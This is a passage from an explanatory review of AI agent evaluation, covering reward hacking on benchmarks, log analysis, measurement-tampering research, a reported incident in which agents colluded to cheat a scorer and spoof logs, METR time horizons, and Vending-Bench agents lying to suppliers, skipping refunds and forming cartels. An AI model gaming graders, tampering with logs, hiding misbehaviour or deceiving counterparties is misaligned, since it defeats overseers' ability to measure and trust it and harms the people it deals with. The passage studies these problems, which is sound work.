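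So in some of the 57.1% of runs, the agent may have looked up known households without realising that new ones mattered. That explanation is less convincing for the half of the runs in which the prompt warned against relying on shared sources and similar leaks. The rate in those runs was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. In about a third of its reward-hacking runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its approach was valid and submitted the result anyway.

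Gaps between visible and hidden scores are also common where cheating is rare. On OWE-Bench, models scored an average of 18 points higher on the cases they could see than on the hidden ones, although only 1.3% of runs contained an exploit attempt. The average gap was 10.6 points on tasks whose hidden cases resembled the visible ones and 23.8 points on tasks where they differed by design. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a 35-point gap and would have ranked fifth instead of eighth if the benchmark had scored only the visible cases. Reporting the hidden score corrects for the gap whatever its cause, so an evaluator doesn't need to decide whether each agent cheated or overfitted.

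### Reading the full record of a run

To find out why an agent got its score, someone has to read what it did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, ask evaluators to keep and study the complete log: the instructions and tools the agent received, each action and its result, and the grader's decision with its reasons. They read hundreds of logs from public leaderboards and compared their findings with reports from organisations that test AI systems.

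Reading an agent's logs can show that its score is too high or too low. Some agents in hacking contests found the answers in online blogs, and some web-browsing agents went straight to a copy of the benchmark's data. In some evaluations, by contrast, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, accepted such a narrow range of answers that it understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

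Kirgis and colleagues also studied the airline tasks in τ-bench, using a measure that requires an agent to succeed at the same task in all five of five attempts. They conclude that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led the benchmark to understate leading agents' abilities by nearly 50%. The benchmark also gave too high a score to the empty agent that Zhu and colleagues tested.

A log can also show differences between failures that receive the same score. One coding agent may fail because of a typing error and another because it deleted a whole branch of the project. Both score zero, but a company deciding which to deploy would care a great deal about the difference.

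Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a better benchmark wouldn't remove the need to read logs, because designers can't anticipate every exploit and some safety problems don't affect the outcome. For example, an agent may consider deceiving its evaluators and then answer honestly. This argument is persuasive for a new benchmark, where nobody yet knows what the agents will try, but it's a weaker case for relying on logs alone. Logs are usually too long for people to read in full, so model judges do much of the reading and miss some cases, as Anthropic's first detector did. Wang and colleagues add that reading a log reveals a weakness only after an agent has used it.

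The amount of reading needed depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases would show that an agent sometimes deletes databases. But correcting a score for cheating requires an estimate of how often the agent cheated across all runs, including the cases readers missed.

### Measurement tampering

A log is itself a measurement, and an agent might falsify it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines *measurement tampering* as manipulating several measurements at once to make it look as though the system has achieved a good result when it hasn't. This kind of tampering defeats a natural defence against gaming, which is to add more measurements.

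Their simplest example is a small computer program about a diamond in a vault. Three sensors report the shine, hardness and name of the vault's contents. Without tampering, all three are positive because the diamond is there. In a tampered run, a thief takes the diamond, a hard rock satisfies one sensor, and altered code makes the other two report what they would have reported before the theft. Someone who sees only the sensor readings can't distinguish the two cases.

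The researchers tried to distinguish real successes from fake ones using a language model's internal activity. They assumed that people understand some simple cases well enough to rule out tampering, but that in harder cases nobody knows which successes are real. They scored each detector by the probability that it would rank a real success above a fake one, where 0.5 is chance. One method looked for traces of disagreement between sensors, on the theory that botched tampering causes it.

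Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault data. Three of them also beat the baselines on invented stories about an AI system told to make a profit, but did much worse than a detector trained on the correct answers. No method did much better than the baselines on short programs with test cases, the data closest to real software work.

In 2023, the researchers had to write the tampering themselves. In 2026, Wang and colleagues cited an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview in which a model used an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved tampering attempts on a much larger scale.

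### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face the week before. OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

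About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheated results, and some tried to tamper with logs.

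The investigators judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers. They inferred this motive from what the agents did and wrote, so it's less certain than the count of messages. If they're right, the grader had become the target of the agents' work. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. This may be the most troubling figure in the case for an evaluator who relies on log analysis. The logging has to run somewhere the agent can't reach, as the grader does in OWE-Bench.

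### A grader that doesn't depend on the agent's honesty

Evaluators can grade mathematical proofs without trusting the agent or relying on a log. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A fairly small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The theorem holds regardless of how the agent found the proof, although an agent that copied it from a blog would deserve no credit for ability.

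If Lean accepts a proof, the statement, exactly as written, follows from the axioms and definitions in use, provided that the kernel has no relevant bug and the evaluator runs it on a system the agent hasn't altered. An agent could try to add the conclusion as an axiom, but an evaluator can easily catch this because Lean can list the axioms behind any proof.

It is harder to check whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Two primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, are called twin primes, and nobody has published an accepted proof that there are infinitely many pairs. A correct formal version would state that for every number *n* there is a prime *p* larger than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime. If the author leaves out "larger than *n*", the statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*. Lean would accept the short proof, and a careless reader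 might announce that the twin prime problem had been solved.

Definitions can cause the same trouble less visibly. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A statement that looks standard may therefore mean something else. The risk is greater when the agent writes the formal statement as well as the proof, because it can pass by choosing an easier statement to prove.

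In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the company warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have to check those line by line. For the rest, Lean can check the proof, but a mathematician still has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it relies on, with the claim in the manuscript.

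## METR's time horizon and the treatment of cheating

An evaluator who catches an agent cheating still has to decide how to score the run. When Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results, the choice of scoring rule changed the result by less than a point. For METR's *time horizon*, a widely quoted measure of what AI agents can do, a similar choice changed one model's result from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

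The measure expresses an agent's ability in terms of how long tasks take people. An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The agent may need much less time. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running page of results, that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

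### From passes and fails to hours

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the time horizon method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts at each. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours and a fourth gives up, the geometric mean is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is four hours.

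The agent then gets six independent runs at each task, and each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets a pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR rates at eight hours each, the pass mark is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

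Here *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how steeply *p* falls with each doubling of *t*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of four hours and a slope β of 0.6. For an 80% chance of success, β times the number of halvings must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. The task must therefore be 1.386/0.6 = 2.31 halvings shorter than four hours, which makes it about 48 minutes long.

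| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

Because the curve is fairly flat, small changes in success rate change the horizon a lot. If the same agent succeeded at 60% of four-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the slope stayed the same, its horizon would rise from four hours to about 6.4 hours.

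### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

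METR uses language models and keyword searches to find such runs in the records, and its staff also look manually. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

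An example with one task shows how the results can differ so much. Suppose an agent makes six runs at a 16-hour task, with one honest success, two honest failures and three cheating runs. Its success rate is 1/6 if cheating counts as failure, 1/3 if METR discards the cheating runs, and 2/3 if cheating counts as success. With a slope of 0.6, those rates would correspond to horizons of about 2.5, 7 and 36 hours.

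Each rule is defensible. Counting a cheating run as a failure makes sense because the agent hasn't done the task as set, and a developer who wants working software gets nothing from a leaked answer. But a score of zero may understate the agent's ability, as it may for the flagged BrowseComp answers.

Discarding the runs in which a model cheated avoids guessing what an honest attempt would have produced. This works well if cheating is unrelated to difficulty, but models probably cheat most where honest work is hardest, in which case the remaining runs overstate their ability. Discarding also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper limit of its time horizon estimate exceeds five years of full-time work.

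Counting cheating as success suits someone who wants to know what a model can get done by any means, since finding an exploit takes skill. But the resulting time horizon is no longer meaningful in hours. Reading a leaked answer may take the same effort whether the task would take a person one hour or twenty, so human working time is a poor measure of how hard the agent's job was.

METR considered none of the three figures robust, because they depended heavily on which cheating METR detected and how it scored that cheating. The highest figure was also far outside the range the tasks cover. METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

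If time horizons double every four months, as METR earlier estimated, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours is about a year and a half of progress. A reader comparing two models' horizons therefore needs to know how often each one cheated. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour horizon roughly level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, but the comparison holds only under METR's usual rule.

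Under any of these rules, the horizon doesn't measure whether a model acts as asked. Under the usual rule, a model that can't do a task and a model that cheats on it both score zero. METR reported separately that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and that incidents inside OpenAI included attempts to have another copy of the model hide evidence. METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, but could become more worried about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

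### Too few tasks that models fail

METR can locate the 50% point accurately only if the suite contains tasks that the model usually fails. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. Even so, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as nearly saturated.

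Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours and concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

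When the data constrain a curve this weakly, the fitting method matters more. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the fitted parameters from taking extreme values, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. If such a penalty makes the curve too flat, a model that passes most of the suite gets too long a horizon, because the curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. A 20% error is small beside an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but it shifts several models' horizons in the same direction.

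A small suite may also be easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks fell in one important range of lengths and that METR's published descriptions show what they involve. Six tasks were between two and four hours long, and most of those were hacking contests. A developer could train a model on hacking contests and raise its time horizon without making it much better at other software work. The post doesn't show that anyone has done this, but developers have a motive. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for higher time horizons.

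### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The horizon also depends on accurate human times. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates or the time a tester took during quality checks. Timing a very long task takes a professional a day or more per attempt, so estimates are probably most common for the longest tasks, where the leading models' horizons fall.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to the human sample as well as the tasks, calling the sample exceedingly small and biased, drawn from the researchers' peers. METR says its contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It also says their times probably overstate how long an expert would need in everyday work, because the contractors come to each task without knowing the project. METR therefore compares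 its agents with a new hire or a freelance contractor.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how much errors in the human times could affect the horizons. METR treats each time as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the models' intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the times from successful attempts indicated.

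The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor too, so the growth rate stays the same. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizons would be growing faster than the published ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

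Even perfectly measured human times may be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for an AI system. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The paper used the systems' results to estimate how difficulty varies with human time, whereas METR assumes it rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and the relationship was close to METR's assumption elsewhere.

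A tenfold rise from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI system than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. According to Lee, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1. Most of that rise is in the flat region, so it probably reflects a smaller gain in ability than the later rise from 40 minutes to several hours.

### Reliability, and the choice of 50% or 80%

Few people would give important work to an agent that fails half the time. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found were roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizons, as in the worked example. Both grew at a similar rate on METR's tasks.

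Time horizons at higher reliability are hard to measure. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks and would be much more sensitive to broken tasks. If scoring faults made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

A 50% success rate can also mean either that an agent has an even chance on every task or that it always passes half of them and always fails the rest. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long. GPT-5 passed about a third of the tasks every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the others. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed tasks, so a user would do better to learn which kinds of task it can do.

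Differences between tasks also undermine a popular interpretation of the curve. In 2025 Ord suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, which gives the agent a half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would then have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes instead of 48. After later curve fits, he concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. If so, an agent that had completed the first hours of a long task would be increasingly likely to finish it.

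*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the horizon data can't support this conclusion. Suppose the risk per minute is constant within each task but high for half of the tasks and low for the others. Among long tasks, almost all the successes come from the low-risk half, so the average curve flattens as if the risk had fallen over time. Telling the two explanations apart requires repeated runs of the same task.

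### Messier tasks and a new suite

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and they don't involve working with other people. Few punish mistakes or require an agent to use a limited resource carefully. Witkin considers the tasks so unrealistic that the results give almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate jobs. It says that real work is usually messier, that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that horizons differ greatly between fields. Its study of software maintainers found a similar drop in agents' performance when people judged whole changes instead of relying on tests. METR responds that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, though from different levels. That growth is better evidence of rapid progress than of any particular number of hours.

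On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, so the exact values should be treated with some caution.

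The models did less well on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests address the complaint that METR measures only what a program can check, but they bring back the human disagreement that automatic scoring was supposed to avoid.

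### Research tasks inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a comparison with real work because it gives agents' estimated success rates on the company's own research tasks, grouped by how long a person would need. The last two rows of the table are rough estimates from drawing METR's curve through two points, one for each group, placed at the middle of the group's time range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

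| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The calculation uses only two points, the minimum needed to draw such a curve, so it can't test whether the curve has the right shape. The 80% values are especially uncertain because they lie far below two hours. Taken at face value, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. A reader can therefore infer rapid progress or very little from the same data, depending on the success rate they choose.

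In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam emphasises the 80% success rate. He estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's data are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and Naam concludes that they badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

Those multiples probably exaggerate the problem. They compare the companies' figures with horizons that were projected from a general capability index rather than measured directly by METR. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was four hours, or 15 times Naam's figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. The two figures also have different human baselines. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert who knows the field could be up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. At that extreme, work that takes a contractor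 four hours would take an expert 24 minutes, which is close to Naam's figure.

Some of the gap is probably real, since OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October and their agents still fell short. Success also depended on the type of task as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

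## Vending-Bench and the bank balance as a score

In *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the bank balance at the end. The benchmark comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses. Unlike the separate pass-or-fail tasks METR uses to build its time horizon, running a business has no pass mark, and a bad decision in the first week can still be costing money months later.

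### A simulated year of trading

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the vending machine's location. It searches the internet for suppliers, orders stock by email, moves deliveries from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones expect the agent to haggle. Deliveries can arrive late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

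Andon Labs tells the agent that only its final balance counts, so stock left in the machine on the last day is worth nothing. The published score is the average of five runs.

An agent that does nothing fails this test, unlike the empty agent in τ-bench. The fees come to $730 a year, and the starting money covers only 250 days of them. Andon Labs ends a run once the agent has missed the fee for more than ten days in a row, so an idle agent's run would end around day 261.

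The balance is also hard to fake. The simulation keeps the account, so an agent that only claims to have made a sale earns nothing. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a good result requires the agent to buy cheaply, keep the machine full and price sensibly for months. According to Andon Labs, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. An agent could still exploit a flaw in the simulation, as BenchJack did with flaws in other benchmarks. It can also make money without any such flaw by cheating its simulated suppliers and customers.

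### How noisy five runs are

Summing thousands of decisions evens out small strokes of luck but not big mistakes. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 sent over $9,000 to a supplier for an overpriced "membership". That loss would lower a five-run average by at least $1,800. Early mistakes may matter even more, because an agent that wastes its first $500 can't buy stock to earn the money back.

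On the leaderboard in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 ± $1,181, a difference of $245. If the margins are standard errors, the standard error of that difference is √(2,094² + 1,181²), or about $2,400. If they are standard deviations between runs, it is about $1,075. Either way, the difference is too small to tell from these runs which model is better.

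GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by much more: $4,333, or nearly 40%. That is about four standard errors if the margins are standard deviations but only 1.8 if they are standard errors, so even this lead could be less certain than it looks.

### Scores so far

Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478, according to the business magazine Inc. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached $8,018, Opus 4.7 $10,937 and Opus 5 $11,182. GPT-6 Astra holds the record at $15,515.

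Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds six runs each for three later models. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Newer models don't always earn more. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, made $5,422, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro.

Andon Labs fits a trend line to the leading models' bank balances that rises by $822 a month. The line includes only models that set a record, so the regressional problem applies, because selecting the highest scores also selects for luck. But the overall rise is far too large for luck to explain.

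The models also have a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times Astra's balance. Because this figure is an estimate, it is a weaker comparison than the timed human attempts METR uses.

The bank balance excludes the cost of running the agent. A year of Vending-Bench costs about $810 in model provider fees with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. After those fees, Astra's lead over Sol falls from $1,087 to $381. Someone choosing an agent for a single vending machine would probably consider the two equally good.

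### Solo scores and the Arena

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents operate machines at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and send money, but each has its own score. Price wars are common, and how much each agent earns depends partly on its rivals. GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 over four Arena games, about $3,900 less than it made alone.

Some press reports have mixed up the two tests. Andon Labs lists Opus 5's $11,182 on the leaderboard for agents that run a machine alone, and its September post repeats the figure among the solo results. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes it to a year of competitive operation and says Opus 5 achieved it partly by breaking agreements with rival agents, but no rivals took part in the solo runs.

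In the Arena round of July 2026, Opus 5 came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. These figures come from the Japanese technology site TechFeed, which reports the Arena and solo results separately. Opus 5 colluded with rivals in the Arena, but its record was on the solo leaderboard, which it led and where collusion was impossible. The article TechFeed was summarising had a headline saying that Opus 5 had colluded with rivals "to win", which wrongly suggests that price-fixing produced the record.

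### Lies, refunds and price agreements

Andon Labs reads the agents' emails, notes and reasoning to find out how they made their money. Models often misremember prices, so a false statement counts as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This standard is stricter than OverclaimBench's, which required no judgement about intent. A second reader could apply much of the Andon Labs standard from the record alone.

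Opus 5.5 met that standard on day 200 of one run. It multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged roughly those amounts for months, though it had dealt with that distributor for only about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had asked for and failed to get. That supplier matched the invented price.

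Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier, although it had bought from others. The supplier cut its prices by 40%, according to the website Claude World. At the end of its year, the model listed avoiding refunds as one of its successful strategies and estimated that it had saved hundreds of dollars.

Unpaid refunds barely affect the balance. TechRepublic reports that across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. That is about $1 a run for Opus 5 and $109 for Sol, or 1.5% of Sol's balance. A difference that small can't be distinguished from noise in a five-run average, so even an evaluator who knew what to look for could not tell from the balance whether an agent treats its customers fairly.

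Price agreements are harder to judge. TechFeed describes how GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell a drink below $2.15, then immediately sold it for $2.14. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and lowered its own price too. Opus 5 later rejected another price floor because the agreement might violate the Sherman Act, the American law against cartels. Yet it also proposed that the rivals divide the products among themselves, which the Act can also forbid. When it offered a truce, it planned in its private reasoning to appear cooperative while still undercutting the others on the most profitable products.

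Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. These counts don't measure how much harm each model did. An agent that breaks a secret price agreement deceives a rival but gives customers a lower price, whereas an agent that keeps the agreement may go on overcharging them. Ranking the models by number of cartels could therefore reverse the order given by number of broken agreements.

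The table shows the solo balances of eight models next to their conduct in solo and Arena runs.

| Model | Average solo balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, ignored refund requests, and proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
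| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented rival quotes and paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and customers and organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and refunded every customer |

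The models with the highest and lowest balances were both honest with suppliers. Eight models are too few to show that honesty has no effect on earnings, but there is no sign in the table that a high balance requires lying or that a low one indicates good conduct.

### Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less

Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had both deceived suppliers and customers, as had Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in a different way. Andon Labs found no such deception by Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Opus 4.8 still joined price-fixing schemes, though less often than its predecessors, and in one case raised its core drink prices by about 34%. It also earned much less than the previous Opus and Sonnet models, so anyone judging by the balance alone would have considered it worse than them.

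Most of Opus 4.8's losses came from behaviour that honesty doesn't require. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it kept the price of Coke well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped, and called this "premium positioning". In a post collected by Backlist, one of Andon Labs' founders links the poor result to weak robustness against adversarial agents, which Anthropic describes in the model's system card.

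Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and one of its methods was inventing quotes. Honesty may therefore account for part of the gap, but nobody has separated the effect of the invented quotes from that of ordinary persistence.

A published score also depends partly on the reasoning setting, which has nothing to do with business sense or ethics. At the "Max" setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it filled its context window more often. Each time, the system had to compress the earlier conversation into a summary, and Andon Labs suspects that the model lost information as a result. At the lower "High" setting, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

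Andon Labs also looked at why Opus 4.8 behaved well. When the model turned down a dishonest plan, it usually seemed worried about being punished, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about integrity. If that reasoning reflects what drives the model, it may not behave well where it expects no punishment, so even a clean record is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Whether the instructions explain the misconduct

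An instruction to earn money, even an emphatic one, doesn't clearly give permission to lie, and plenty of people would refuse to lie for a score. Andon Labs told the agents that the final balance was all that mattered, and the instructions have included a line telling them to do whatever it takes to maximise it. Defenders of the models can argue that lying to a simulated supplier is therefore within the stated rules of the game, as bluffing is in Diplomacy, but Diplomacy players have all agreed to a game of deception.

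The results partly support the reply. GPT-6 Astra earned the most money under the same target and never lied, so the instructions don't require lying, though they may make it more likely. According to TechRepublic, a clear ban on coercion reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested on the Manager Coercion Benchmark. Repeating Vending-Bench with one added sentence forbidding false claims would show how much of the lying comes from the instructions, and a model that still lied would be much more worrying.

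Another objection is that the models often recognised that they were in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a refund because the customers were simulated. Opus 4.8 reasoned that price coordination was allowed "in this sim". An agent that cheats customers it recognises as simulated may still treat real ones properly.

The excuse that simulated misconduct hurts nobody doesn't fit some of Fable 5's behaviour well. The model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting it as "market stabilization", with "plausible deniability". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so, though that fraud would have been simulated too. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than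 misconduct that does serious harm, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

The samples are small here too. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models had the same underlying tendency, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate prices was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

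In comments reported by TechFeed, Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, argues that no one has shown that models can reliably tell a benchmark from real business. If they can't, a model that cheats customers it classifies as simulated will sometimes cheat real ones.

### Anthropic's description of Opus 5

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported that the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Opus 5's overall score for misaligned behaviour was 2.3, which TechFeed says Anthropic presented as lower risk than Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5. The reports that Opus 5 had invented supplier quotes and broken eleven agreements came out five days later.

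The two accounts can both be true, since a model can have the lowest rate in its family and still deceive in some settings. The results for Opus 4.8 are harder to reconcile, because Anthropic rated Opus 5 as less risky than Opus 4.8 in its tests, while Andon Labs found supplier deception in Opus 5 but not in Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's score came from a standard set of audit environments, whereas the Arena combines a profit target with rivals and a management that never steps in. Agents there could report misconduct, but they always got the automatic reply that the report "may or may not be acted upon". It is not surprising that such different tests produced opposite rankings, given how poorly behaviour carried over between scenarios in Blandfort and Pawar's study. A buyer who wants an agent to negotiate with suppliers would learn more from Andon Labs' result, while one who wants a general assistant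 might reasonably give more weight to Anthropic's.

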